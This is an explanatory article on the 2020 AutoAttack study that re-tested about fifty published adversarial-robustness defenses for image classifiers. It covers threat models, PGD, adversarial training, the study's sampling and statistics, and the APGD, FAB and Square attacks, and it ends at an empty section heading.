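# The 2020 AutoAttack re-evaluation of about fifty published adversarial defenses

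## Robust accuracy and why published figures were in doubt

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested more than fifty image classifiers against the same set of four attacks, which they named AutoAttack. The classifiers came from 35 papers, each proposing a defense, which is a way of building or training a classifier so that small, deliberate changes to an image do not make it misclassify the image. Of the 49 classifiers that always return the same output for the same image, 48 were less robust than their papers reported, 13 of them by more than ten percentage points. Every classifier with a random component was also less robust than reported.

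AutoAttack later became the field's usual way to measure adversarial robustness. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) used it to build *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, which *VanillaBench* (2026) still describes as the most widely used standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness.

### What the attacker may change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. "Slightly" needs a definition, and the field supplies one with a threat model: the set of changes that the attacker may make. Write the image as a list of numbers $x$, its correct class as $y$ and the change as $\delta$. The usual threat models allow every $\delta$ whose size is at most a fixed budget $\varepsilon$:

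$$\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

The subscript $p$ specifies how size is measured. For $p=\infty$, the size of $\delta$ is the largest change to any single number in the image. For $p=2$, it is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The allowed images form the $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_2$ ball around $x$.

Many of the 2020 results concern CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 small color photographs in ten classes such as truck and airplane. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values apiece, or 3,072 values in all. An image file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers divide by 255 to scale it to between 0 and 1. The standard $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon = 8/255$ therefore lets an attacker change every value by up to 8 levels in either direction, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The standard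 $\ell_2$ budget for the same images, $\varepsilon = 0.5$, is shared across all the values. An attacker can use it to change every value by about 2.3 levels, or to change a single value by half of its full range and leave the rest as they were.

Real attackers need not respect such limits. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls this kind of threat model highly limited, but justifies it because a classifier that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. The paper also requires attacks to stay within the threat model stated in the defense's paper. If a defense claims robustness up to 8/255, an adversarial example at 16/255 may be interesting but does not refute the claim.

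Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can differentiate through it. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, which may be scores for all classes or just the winning label. Most defense papers claim white-box robustness, following the old cryptographic principle that the enemy should be assumed to know the system. A black-box attack is also a legitimate test of a white-box claim, because an attacker who has the whole model can still use attacks that need only its outputs.

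### Robust accuracy

For ordinary accuracy, one runs the classifier on test images and counts the right answers. The quantity one would like to know for robustness is the share of test images that no allowed change can flip. With $n$ test images, and $f(x)$ for the class that the classifier assigns to $x$, it is

$$R^{*} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\,f(x_i+\delta)=y_i \ \text{ for every allowed } \delta\,\big]$$

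where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The trouble is the word "every". Croce and colleagues note that computing this number exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which in practice means hopeless for the networks anyone uses. Random sampling does not rescue the situation. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion: a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching it, while an adversary who searches for the failure may find it at once.

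So the figure that papers print as robust accuracy is something weaker, the share of test images that stay correctly classified under a particular attack. Call it $R_A$ for an attack $A$. An image that no allowed change can flip will survive any attack whatever, and therefore

$$R^{*} \le R_A$$

An image that survives $A$, on the other hand, may still be misclassified under a stronger attack. Robust accuracy under an attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and how close the bound is depends on how strong the attack was. (Other methods prove lower bounds, called certified accuracy, but these are often far below the true value.) A high figure in a defense paper can come from a strong defense or a weak attack, and readers can't tell which from the figure alone.

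### Projected gradient descent

White-box attacks search for a harmful $\delta$ with calculus. A classifier computes one raw score per class, the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$, and its answer is the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

and the cross-entropy loss, $L = -\log p_y$, is large when the correct class has little probability. Training lowers this loss by adjusting the weights. An attacker leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by adjusting the image.

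The standard way to do so is projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made popular. For an $\ell_\infty$ threat model, one starts at a random point in the ball around $x$ and repeats

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each of the 3,072 values, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly the step size $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then clips any value that is more than $\varepsilon$ from the original or outside the valid range. The attack is called descent because it descends the negative of the loss, which raises the loss itself. If the model misclassifies the final image, the attack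 has succeeded on that image.

Whoever runs PGD has to choose the step size, the number of steps, the number of random restarts and the loss. When training on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2 levels each, with a budget that let each pixel value change by up to 8 levels in either direction. Seven such steps can move a value by at most 14 levels, nearly the full width of its 16-level range. If the steps are far too small, the attack may run out of iterations before it finds an image that the model misclassifies.

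### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues also turned the attack into a defense. Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the worst-case loss small:

$$\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximization finds the attack, and the outer minimization trains the network against it. In practice, each training step runs PGD against the current weights on a batch of training images, then updates the weights as usual using the altered images and their correct labels. Danskin's theorem justifies this procedure when the function is smooth and the maximum is exact. Neither condition holds for neural networks, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training.

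The resulting CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of untouched test images correctly, whereas the wider of the paper's two architectures reached 95.2% with ordinary training. Under attack at the same budget of 8 levels, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 56.1% against a single gradient step, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Each of these three figures is an upper bound on the network's true robust accuracy at that budget, so the lowest is the most informative.

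The evidence that 45.8% is close to the true robust accuracy comes from an experiment by Mądry and colleagues. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at many different places with very similar losses. From this they conjectured that no gradient-based attack would find points with much higher loss than PGD does. They conceded that isolated points of this kind might exist, so the experiment supports the conjecture but doesn't prove it. The conjecture also offers little assurance about networks whose gradients are flawed in some way. For example, when they trained networks with the single-step attack at large budgets, the networks overfitted to its narrow range of examples and showed no robustness to PGD.

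Still, in 2022 Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues counted adversarial training and its variants as the only general-purpose defenses that nobody had circumvented (*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*).

### Earlier rounds of broken defenses

Most other proposed defenses did much worse, and their original evaluations had usually relied on attacks that were poorly suited to them.

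Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten methods, from seven papers, for detecting adversarial examples rather than classifying them correctly. They defeated all ten with attacks that took the detector into account. One method added an "adversarial" class to a classifier of handwritten digits and trained it to put altered images there. It caught 98.5% of the adversarial images made without regard to the detector. When Carlini and Wagner ran the same attack algorithm against the network with the extra class, the attack succeeded on every image, and the average size of the change grew only about 10%, from 2.05 to 2.26 in Euclidean length.

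An adaptive attack is designed for one particular defense, with full knowledge of how that defense works. Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, explained the need for such attacks with a toy cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places. If the only known attack shifts the letters back by 13, changing the shift to 14 defeats that attack but adds no security. Similarly, a classifier that resists earlier attacks may be no more secure than the classifiers those attacks broke.

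In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined all nine defenses at ICLR 2018, a leading conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on gradient masking, meaning that the model's gradients were useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples existed. Athalye and colleagues worked around this and broke six of the seven completely and one partially. Four of the CIFAR-10 defenses, tested without any adversarial training that their papers had added, ended with robust accuracy between 0% and 9%. Adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues practiced it kept 47%, and its claims held. Because the nine were all the defenses of their kind at the conference, not a selection of suspect ones, the proportion that relied on gradient masking gives some indication of how common the problem was.

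Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) reached a similar view in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, using gradient-free attacks to reduce the accuracy of several recent defenses to nearly zero. They argued that a weak attack sets up a substitute target, and that a model can learn to do well on it without improving its true worst-case performance.

### Guidelines, and why they did not settle the matter

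By early 2019, Carlini and colleagues, who had repeatedly broken defenses, had written guidelines for testing them. They asked anyone proposing a defense to state a precise threat model and then try in earnest to defeat it with adaptive attacks. They also included a long checklist of common errors, which they described as "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They thought it likely that some completely ineffective defenses would satisfy every item, and they pointed out that some of the strongest known defenses, including adversarial training, did not.

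Independent re-evaluation could not keep pace with new defenses. By the guidelines' estimate, one paper re-evaluated old defenses for every ten that proposed new ones. The work was also slow. For the ICLR 2018 study, Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long re-implementing the defenses as attacking them.

The advice changed how researchers evaluated defenses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share of defense papers with an adaptive evaluation rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They took thirteen recent defenses from leading conferences and broke every one, at least in part, using only well-known techniques. A common mistake in the original evaluations was to reuse an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and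 colleagues chose the thirteen to illustrate different strategies, so their result is not a failure rate for the field, but it does show that an adaptive evaluation did not guarantee a sound figure.

Croce and Hein argue that even researchers who tried to follow the guidelines went wrong because no existing protocol worked reliably without tuning the attack for each new defense. With PGD, for example, the user must choose the step size, number of iterations, number of restarts and loss. That user is usually the defense's inventor, who has an interest in the attack failing. Croce and Hein present this explanation as their opinion. The many reported figures that turned out too high fit it well, but they don't prove that poor tuning was the cause in each case.

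Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a set of attacks that the user does not have to tune. In the same year, Tramèr and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite, that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and that a person has to design one for each defense. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for any new defense and explicitly did not present it as the ultimate attack.

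## Selecting the defenses and making their figures comparable

For each defense, the study compares the reported accuracy, which is the robust accuracy that the defense's inventors published, with the robust accuracy that remains after AutoAttack. The drop is the first number minus the second, in percentage points. It is easy to interpret when both numbers describe the same network, images and budget. In some cases at least one of these differs, which affects how much can be concluded from the drop.

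Croce and Hein attacked 49 deterministic models, 43 under $\ell_\infty$ threat models and 6 under $\ell_2$. They also published nine rows of results for randomized models. Besides CIFAR-10, they used CIFAR-100 (the same format but with 100 classes), MNIST (small grayscale images of handwritten digits), and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes).

| Dataset | Norm | Budget $\varepsilon$ | Deterministic models | Randomized rows |
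|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$ | 8/255 | 25 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$ | 0.031 | 3 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$ | 4/255 | 1 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$ | 0.02 | 2 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$ | 0.5 | 5 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_\infty$ | 8/255 | 2 | 0 |
| MNIST | $\ell_\infty$ | 0.3 | 9 | 0 |
| ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$ | 4/255 | 1 | 0 |
| ImageNet | $\ell_2$ | 3 | 1 | 0 |
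| Total | | | 49 | 9 |

The nine randomized rows cover six classifiers, because three versions of one defense, JEM, appear at two budgets each. One of the 35 papers counted is actually a software library that Engstrom and colleagues released on GitHub. Smaller totals for the classifiers also circulate, because an early version of the study covered just over 40. Croce and Hein added CIFAR-100 and the $\ell_2$ models on CIFAR-10 in August 2020, according to *AutoAttack* (2020), the page that accompanies their code.

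The 49 deterministic models come from 32 of the 35 sources, and 13 of those sources supplied 30 of the models, so some models share the same idea. For instance, two papers by Pang and colleagues each appear twice, once with adversarial training added and once without. Thirteen of the 49 models lost more than ten points, and they come from 10 of the 32 sources, so counting by source instead of by model changes the proportion only slightly.

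### Where the models came from

It is best to attack the network that a defense's inventors trained, since their claim is about that network or one very like it. Of the 49 deterministic models, 42 were publicly available, and Croce and Hein obtained four more from the inventors. For the remaining three, they had to train new networks with the inventors' released code. Among the randomized rows, the six for JEM use public models, and the other three use models that the inventors sent.

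Most of the defenses had passed peer review at a leading conference. NeurIPS and ICLR account for nine sources each, ICML for five, ICCV for four, CVPR for three, and ECCV and IJCAI for one each. The remaining sources are the software library and two submissions that ICLR 2020 rejected, Zhang and Xu's *Adversarial Interpolation Training* and Kim and Wang's *Sensible Adversarial Learning*. Everything in the sample dates from 2019 or 2020 except the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues.

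Croce and Hein mark which two submissions were rejected. Both lost more than 20 points. A count of published defenses should exclude them, which leaves 11 of 47 models that lost more than ten points. Two of those 11 are among the three retrained models. Excluding all three retrained models as well leaves 9 of 44, or about one in five, compared with slightly more than one in four in the full sample.

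Hein developed one of the defenses in the sample with Augustin and Meinke, which is a potential conflict of interest. That defense lost only 0.36 points. Favoritism is not an obvious explanation, because Croce and Hein used the same attack settings on every deterministic model. A researcher who develops strong attacks is also likely to have already tested his own defense against strong attacks.

### Which defenses are missing

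Several authors did not reply to Croce and Hein's requests, or could supply neither a model nor code. Croce and Hein call their study "by no means an exhaustive survey". They do not say how they chose papers or how many authors they approached, so the response rate can't be calculated. Unlike the complete set of defenses that Athalye and colleagues examined, this sample therefore can't be used to estimate what share of the period's defenses fail.

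The missing defenses could bias the result in either direction. Authors who doubt their defense have a reason not to share it. If some held back for that reason, the missing defenses are probably weaker and the sample understates the problem. But surprisingly high claims attract people who want to test them, and if Croce and Hein pursued those claims harder than modest ones, the sample overstates the problem.

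The sample offers only a little evidence on whether authors who were confident in their defenses were more likely to answer requests for models. All four deterministic models that came directly from authors lost less than three points, which would fit that idea. But those four models come from only three papers, one of them Hein's own, and both models sent by the inventors of ME-Net, a randomized defense, lost more than 20 points.

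### Budgets, images and reported figures

Croce and Hein kept each original paper's budget, even where it differs only slightly from 8/255. Three CIFAR-10 models, for example, have a budget of 0.031, or about 7.9/255. The guidelines of Carlini and colleagues require attacks to keep to the stated budget.

Robust accuracies from different rows cannot always be ranked against each other, because the attack budgets differ. The one deterministic CIFAR-10 model with a budget of 4/255 had a robust accuracy of 56.5%, higher than most of the CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, but it faced changes half as large. One version of JEM had a robust accuracy of 48.0% at 4/255 and only 9.9% at 8/255. Drops in accuracy also depend on the budget. Another version of JEM lost 8.2 points at 4/255 and 13.4 at 8/255, so its drop exceeds ten points only at the larger budget.

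Croce and colleagues wanted their later leaderboard, *RobustBench*, to rank defenses, so they chose a single budget for each dataset and norm, such as 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$ on CIFAR-10. They also used only threat models that matched those used in training. They cite Carlini's criticism that an earlier benchmark, DeepSec, tested defenses under threat models they weren't trained for and allowed excessively large changes to inputs.

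Croce and Hein used the whole test set where they could, which was 10,000 images for MNIST and for each of the two CIFAR datasets. They used 1,000 validation images for ImageNet, and 1,000 images for ME-Net because it takes a lot of computation to run. Randomized models can give different outputs for the same image, so they averaged the robust accuracy of these models over five runs. The standard deviation across runs was at most 0.85 points.

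The reported accuracies are less uniform. Croce and Hein warn that some refer to a subset of the test set, or to a different network trained with the same defense. For adversarial training on CIFAR-10, they list a reported accuracy of 47.04% and find 44.04%, a drop of three points. However, the paper by Mądry and colleagues gives 45.8% under its twenty-step attack, which would make the drop only 1.8 points. The network in the paper also classified 87.3% of untouched images correctly, against 87.14% for the one that Croce and Hein attacked, which suggests that the two networks are different.

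JEM's figures are even less precise. Its inventors plotted robust accuracy against the budget but printed no numbers for the relevant budgets, so Croce and Hein estimated the reported accuracies by extrapolating from tables in a later version of the paper. An error of two or three points would make the decimals meaningless, but it would not account for a version's loss of more than 30 points.

### How large a drop chance can produce

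A subset of the test set may happen to contain easier or harder images than the whole. Suppose a model's robust accuracy under some attack is $p$, and someone measures it on $n$ images drawn at random. About 95% of the time, the result will fall within this distance of $p$:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At $p = 0.5$ the margin is 3.1 percentage points for 1,000 images and 1.0 for 10,000. If the 1,000 images are part of the 10,000, the subset's figure will usually lie within about 2.9 points of the full-set figure. The margin shrinks as accuracy approaches 0% or 100%. At 95% accuracy, which is typical of the MNIST models, it is 1.4 points for 1,000 images.

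If a paper reports 50% on 1,000 images and AutoAttack leaves 48% on the full test set, the two-point drop may be noise. The paper's 1,000 images might have been slightly easy ones, and the original attack might also have left 48% on the full set. If AutoAttack leaves 20%, the gap is nearly ten times the margin of error, and an easy subset can't account for it.

If both figures refer to the same network and the same 10,000 images, however, sampling error plays no part in the drop. A drop of two points means that AutoAttack succeeded on 200 more images than the original attack did. Even a very small drop of this kind proves that the reported accuracy was too high for those images. The margin of one point matters only for predicting how the model would do on new images.

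Croce and Hein do not mark which reported accuracies come from subsets, so a reader has to check the original papers. The decimals give a hint because accuracy on 1,000 images moves in steps of 0.1 points. A figure such as 53.29% must therefore come from a larger set or from an average over several runs, while 62.5% could come from a subset or from rounding.

The same reasoning helps with the two ImageNet models. Their reported accuracies, 33.38% and 35.09%, cannot be single measurements on 1,000 images, but AutoAttack's figures are. Here the possible sampling error is in AutoAttack's figures, with a margin of about 2.8 points. The accuracies dropped by 5.8 and 6.8 points, both more than twice that margin.

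Of the 48 drops among the deterministic models, 20 are smaller than 3.1 points. Some of these may well be noise, but noise can't explain them all, because it would put AutoAttack's figure above the reported one about as often as below it. In the 21 cases where the two figures differ by less than 3.1 points, AutoAttack's was higher only once, by 0.03 points. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that lopsided toward lower figures would occur about once in 100,000 attempts. The true odds are somewhat less extreme, since several models share authors, methods and test images. Some authors may also have published the most favorable of several measurements, which would inflate the reported figures without any weakness in their attacks.

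### Retrained models

With the three retrained models, a bigger worry than sampling error is that Croce and Hein attacked a network the inventors had never seen. Two runs of the same training code can produce different networks, and published code may lack a setting that mattered. Dong (2020), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, avoided this problem by using only the original code and the inventors' own trained models. That benchmark was much smaller, covering three $\ell_\infty$ defenses and two $\ell_2$ ones on CIFAR-10, according to Croce and colleagues. *RobustBench* asks inventors for the trained network itself, and Croce and colleagues label an entry "unverified" if it is missing.

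Running an ordinary attack on a retrained copy and comparing the result with the reported accuracy gives a rough check on the copy. Croce and Hein ran PGD on all the $\ell_\infty$ models for a different purpose, but their results allow this comparison. *You Only Propagate Once*, by Zhang and colleagues, reported an accuracy of 47.98%, and PGD with the cross-entropy loss reduced the copy's accuracy to between 46.0% and 47.2%, depending on the settings. The copy therefore looks like a fair stand-in, and its further fall to 44.8% under AutoAttack is probably evidence about the original too. For a defense by Chan and colleagues, the reported accuracy was 15.5%, but every version of PGD with that loss reduced the copy's accuracy to less than 10%, so either the original attack was weaker or the copy is less robust than the original model.

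The largest drop in the study, from 64.25% to zero on MNIST, also starts from a figure copied from the defense's own paper. In *A Kernelized Manifold Mapping to Diminish the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations*, Asgari Taghanaki, Abhishek and colleagues (2019) tried to push the classes further apart by adding layers to a small network. Their 64.25% comes from a ten-step attack with momentum at a budget of 0.3. Croce and Hein were right to use it, because the paper's PGD result of 81.57% is for a budget of only 0.1.

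The copy does not match the original exactly. It misclassified 1.14% of untouched images, about twice the original's 0.58%. When Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum on the copy, using 100 steps and five restarts, it still classified about 20% of images correctly. That attack is similar to the original one but considerably stronger, so it is unclear how much of the fall from 64% is due to the stronger attack and how much to the copy. Running the original ten-step attack on the copy would have helped to separate the two. A result near 64% would mean that the copy behaves like the original and that the original attack was too weak, while a result near 20% would point to a difference between the networks.

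Croce and Hein are unlikely to have badly misunderstood the method, since they thank Asgari Taghanaki, among others, for help with code, models and questions. Their result shows that the released code can produce a network with no robustness at this budget, which is reason enough not to rely on the method. Someone would have to attack the original weights to establish whether the network Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues measured was equally weak.

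## Running the four attacks with fixed settings

For deterministic models, Croce and Hein's released code runs AutoAttack's four attacks with these default settings:

| Attack | What it looks for | Uses gradients | Work per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | Any harmful change within the budget | Yes | 1 run of 100 iterations |
| APGD on the targeted DLR loss | A harmful change within the budget, aiming at one wrong class per run | Yes | 9 runs of 100 iterations |
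| Targeted FAB | The smallest change that reaches one chosen wrong class | Yes | 9 runs of 100 iterations |
| Square Attack | Any harmful change within the budget | No | 1 run of 5,000 queries |

A query is one submission of an image to the model. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks finds an allowed change that makes the model misclassify it, and as robust otherwise.

### Auto-PGD

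Ordinary PGD keeps the step size its user chose at the start. Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with very large steps to explore the whole ball around the image. When progress stalls, it halves the step size to refine the best point it has found.

Each iteration begins with a normal PGD step from the current point $x^t$, using the current step size $\eta^t$. The result is a provisional point $u^{t+1}$:

$$u^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \eta^{t}\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y))\big)$$

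APGD then goes three quarters of the way to the provisional point and adds a quarter of its previous move:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + 0.75\,(u^{t+1}-x^{t}) + 0.25\,(x^{t}-x^{t-1})\big)$$

The last term, called momentum, damps abrupt reversals. For example, a red value that was 120 in the original image may range from 112 to 128. If it rose from 116 to 120 in the previous iteration and the gradient points toward a further rise, a step of 16 levels gives a provisional value of 136, which the projection clips to 128. The new value is then $120 + 0.75 \times 8 + 0.25 \times 4 = 127$. If the gradient had pointed toward a fall, the provisional value would have been 112 after clipping, and the new value 115. For $\ell_2$ threat models, APGD replaces the sign of the gradient with the gradient divided by its Euclidean length.

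The initial step size is $2\varepsilon$, the full width of the allowed range, or 16 levels at a budget of 8/255.

APGD reconsiders the step size only at certain checkpoints. These divide the run into intervals, and a checkpoint comes at the end of each interval, rounded up to a whole iteration. The first interval takes up 22% of the run. If $s_j$ is the length of the $j$-th interval as a fraction of the run, the next one has the length

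$$s_{j+1} = \max(0.06,\ s_j - 0.03)$$

Each interval between checkpoints is shorter than the one before by 3% of the run, down to a minimum of 6%. With 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. With 1,000 iterations, they fall at 220, 410 and so on, so the attack explores for longer when it has more iterations.

At each checkpoint, APGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

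1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. APGD did not halve the step size at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not increased since then.

At iteration 22, for example, condition 1 halves the step size unless at least 17 of the 22 steps raised the loss. Condition 2 detects attacks that satisfy this 75% rule without making progress. The loss might repeatedly rise for four steps and fall all the way back on the fifth.

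Whenever APGD halves the step size, it returns to the point with the highest loss so far, because a more local search should be centered on the best candidate. If it halves the step at every checkpoint, the size falls from 16 levels to 8, then to 4, and reaches 2 after iteration 57. Mądry and colleagues used a step of 2 levels throughout their adversarial training on CIFAR-10. By the last iteration, APGD's step is one sixteenth of a level.

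### How APGD compares with ordinary PGD

Croce and Hein first compared PGD and APGD on adversarially trained networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, using 1,000 test images each. They ran PGD for 1,000 iterations at seven step sizes, from $\varepsilon/100$ to $2\varepsilon$, and APGD for various numbers of iterations, from 25 to 1,000. PGD's loss usually leveled off early. APGD reached lower robust accuracy than PGD at every number of iterations tested. With more iterations, APGD's loss rose more slowly at first but ended higher.

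They then ran a larger comparison on the models from the main study. APGD's opponents were six versions of PGD, with and without momentum, at step sizes of $\varepsilon/10$, $\varepsilon/4$ and $2\varepsilon$. Every attack had 100 iterations and five restarts. On the 43 $\ell_\infty$ models, APGD left the lowest robust accuracy, or tied for it, on 32 with the cross-entropy loss, 37 with the Carlini-Wagner loss and 35 with the DLR loss. (The next part defines these losses.)

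This test is demanding because it compares APGD with the best of the six versions on each model, and someone evaluating a new defense doesn't know in advance which version that will be. APGD's margin over the best version was often small. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, APGD with cross-entropy left a robust accuracy of 44.56%, while the six versions of PGD left between 44.81% and 46.46%. The greater benefit is protection against a bad choice of step size. On a network that Shafahi and colleagues trained with a form of adversarial training that takes less compute, the six versions left between 43.63% and 48.83%, and APGD left 43.30%.

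With the Carlini-Wagner loss, PGD with a fixed step of $2\varepsilon$ beat APGD by two to seven points on five models, all of which lost more than 20 points in the study as a whole. But that step did worse than smaller ones on most other models, so it would have been a poor default. The choice of attack mattered much less under $\ell_2$ threat models. On the five CIFAR-10 models of that kind, all seven attacks with cross-entropy gave results within 0.21 points of each other.

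### The loss functions

APGD can maximize any loss that grows as the model gets closer to a mistake. In terms of the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$, the cross-entropy loss is

$$\mathrm{CE}(x,y) = -z_y + \log\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}\Big)$$

Adding the same number to every logit leaves this loss unchanged, but multiplying every logit by a positive constant changes it, even though the classifier's decisions stay the same. If the logits are large enough, the gradient can round to exactly zero, so the attack has no direction to follow.

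An older alternative, the Carlini-Wagner (CW) loss, uses only the gap between the best wrong class and the correct one:

$$\mathrm{CW}(x,y) = -z_y + \max_{i\neq y} z_i$$

It is positive exactly when the model misclassifies the image, but it still depends on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein removed that dependence by dividing by another difference of logits. Let $z_{\pi_1} \ge z_{\pi_2} \ge z_{\pi_3} \ge \dots$ be the logits sorted from largest to smallest. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss is

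$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = \frac{\max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

Multiplying all the logits by 10 multiplies the numerator and denominator by 10, so the ratio stays the same. As long as the model is right, the loss lies between −1 and 0, reaching 0 when a wrong class ties with the correct one. Because the denominator contains the third-largest logit, the loss is also higher for images on which the top two logits are close and the rest are far lower.

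Suppose a model with four classes produces the logits 10, 6, 2 and 0, and the first class is correct. The cross-entropy loss is about 0.019, the CW loss is −4 and the DLR loss is −4/8, or −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 10 shrinks the cross-entropy loss to about $4 \times 10^{-18}$ and changes the CW loss to −40, but the DLR loss is still −0.5.

The attacks described so far are untargeted, which means that any wrong class will do. A targeted attack chooses a wrong class $c$ and tries to raise its logit above that of the correct class. The targeted DLR loss is

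$$\mathrm{DLR}_c(x,y) = \frac{z_c - z_y}{z_{\pi_1}-\tfrac{1}{2}(z_{\pi_3}+z_{\pi_4})}$$

The old denominator fails when the target is the class in third place. In the example, the numerator for that target would be 2 − 10 and the denominator 10 − 2, so the loss would stay at −1 and its gradient would be zero for as long as the ranking held. Replacing the third logit in the denominator with the average of the third and fourth gives a loss of −8/9, which can change. The new formula needs at least four classes, one more than the untargeted version.

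AutoAttack makes a separate run for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. That covers every wrong class on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but only 9 of 99 on CIFAR-100 and 9 of 999 on ImageNet. On those two larger sets of classes, the attack relies on the wrong classes with the highest logits also being the easiest to make the model predict.

### The fast adaptive boundary attack

APGD searches within the budget for a point with a high loss, while the fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) searches for the misclassified point closest to the original image. Croce and Hein introduced FAB in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019).

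The boundary between two classes is the set of images on which their logits are equal. For a deep network this surface is curved, but FAB treats it as flat near the current point. The distance from a point to the approximate boundary between the correct class $y$ and another class $c$ is then

$$d_c = \frac{|z_y - z_c|}{\|\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_c\|_q}$$

The denominator is a Euclidean length for an $\ell_2$ threat model ($q = 2$) and a sum of absolute values for an $\ell_\infty$ threat model ($q = 1$). The boundary is farther away when the gap between the logits is larger, and closer when the gradient is steeper. Multiplying all the logits by a constant does not change $d_c$, so FAB, like the DLR loss, does not depend on their scale.

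Each iteration works as follows:

1. Compute the logits and gradients at the current point, and from them the approximate boundary.
2. Find the nearest points on that boundary to the current point and to the original image.
3. Move to a weighted average based on both, so that the search advances toward the boundary but stays near the original image.
4. If the model misclassifies the new point, save it if it is the closest such point so far, then move part of the way back toward the original image and continue.

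The untargeted version of FAB compares the distances to the boundaries with all the other classes and moves toward the nearest one. This requires a gradient for every class, which takes a lot of computation with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The targeted version considers only the boundary with one chosen class, and AutoAttack runs it for nine classes.

FAB can search beyond the budget $\varepsilon$. When the search ends, AutoAttack counts a success if the smallest change FAB found is within the budget.

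### Square Attack

The three attacks above all need useful gradients, but Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) needs only the model's scores. It uses random search, trying random changes and keeping only those that improve the result.

The quantity that the attack lowers, as *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) writes it out, is the margin of the correct class over the best wrong one:

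$$z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i$$

This is the CW loss with its sign reversed. The attack has succeeded once the margin is negative.

For an $\ell_\infty$ threat model, the search begins with a random change that uses the full budget. In each iteration, the attack picks a square at a random position and, for each color channel, sets its pixels to their original values plus or minus $\varepsilon$. It then queries the model and keeps the new square if the margin has fallen. Otherwise, it restores the previous image. Every change it tries uses the full budget, so it wastes no queries on smaller ones.

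The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. At first, each covers 80% of the image, or about 29 by 29 pixels of a 32-by-32 CIFAR-10 image. Later squares are smaller and make finer adjustments. Squares suit convolutional networks, according to *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022). Convolutional filters respond to small patches of neighboring pixels, so changing a whole patch has more effect than changing scattered pixels.

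Andriushchenko and colleagues found that Square Attack, which uses random search, needed on average 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than a recent leading $\ell_\infty$ black-box attack on several ImageNet networks. It also sometimes outperformed white-box attacks on standard benchmarks.

### What "parameter-free" means

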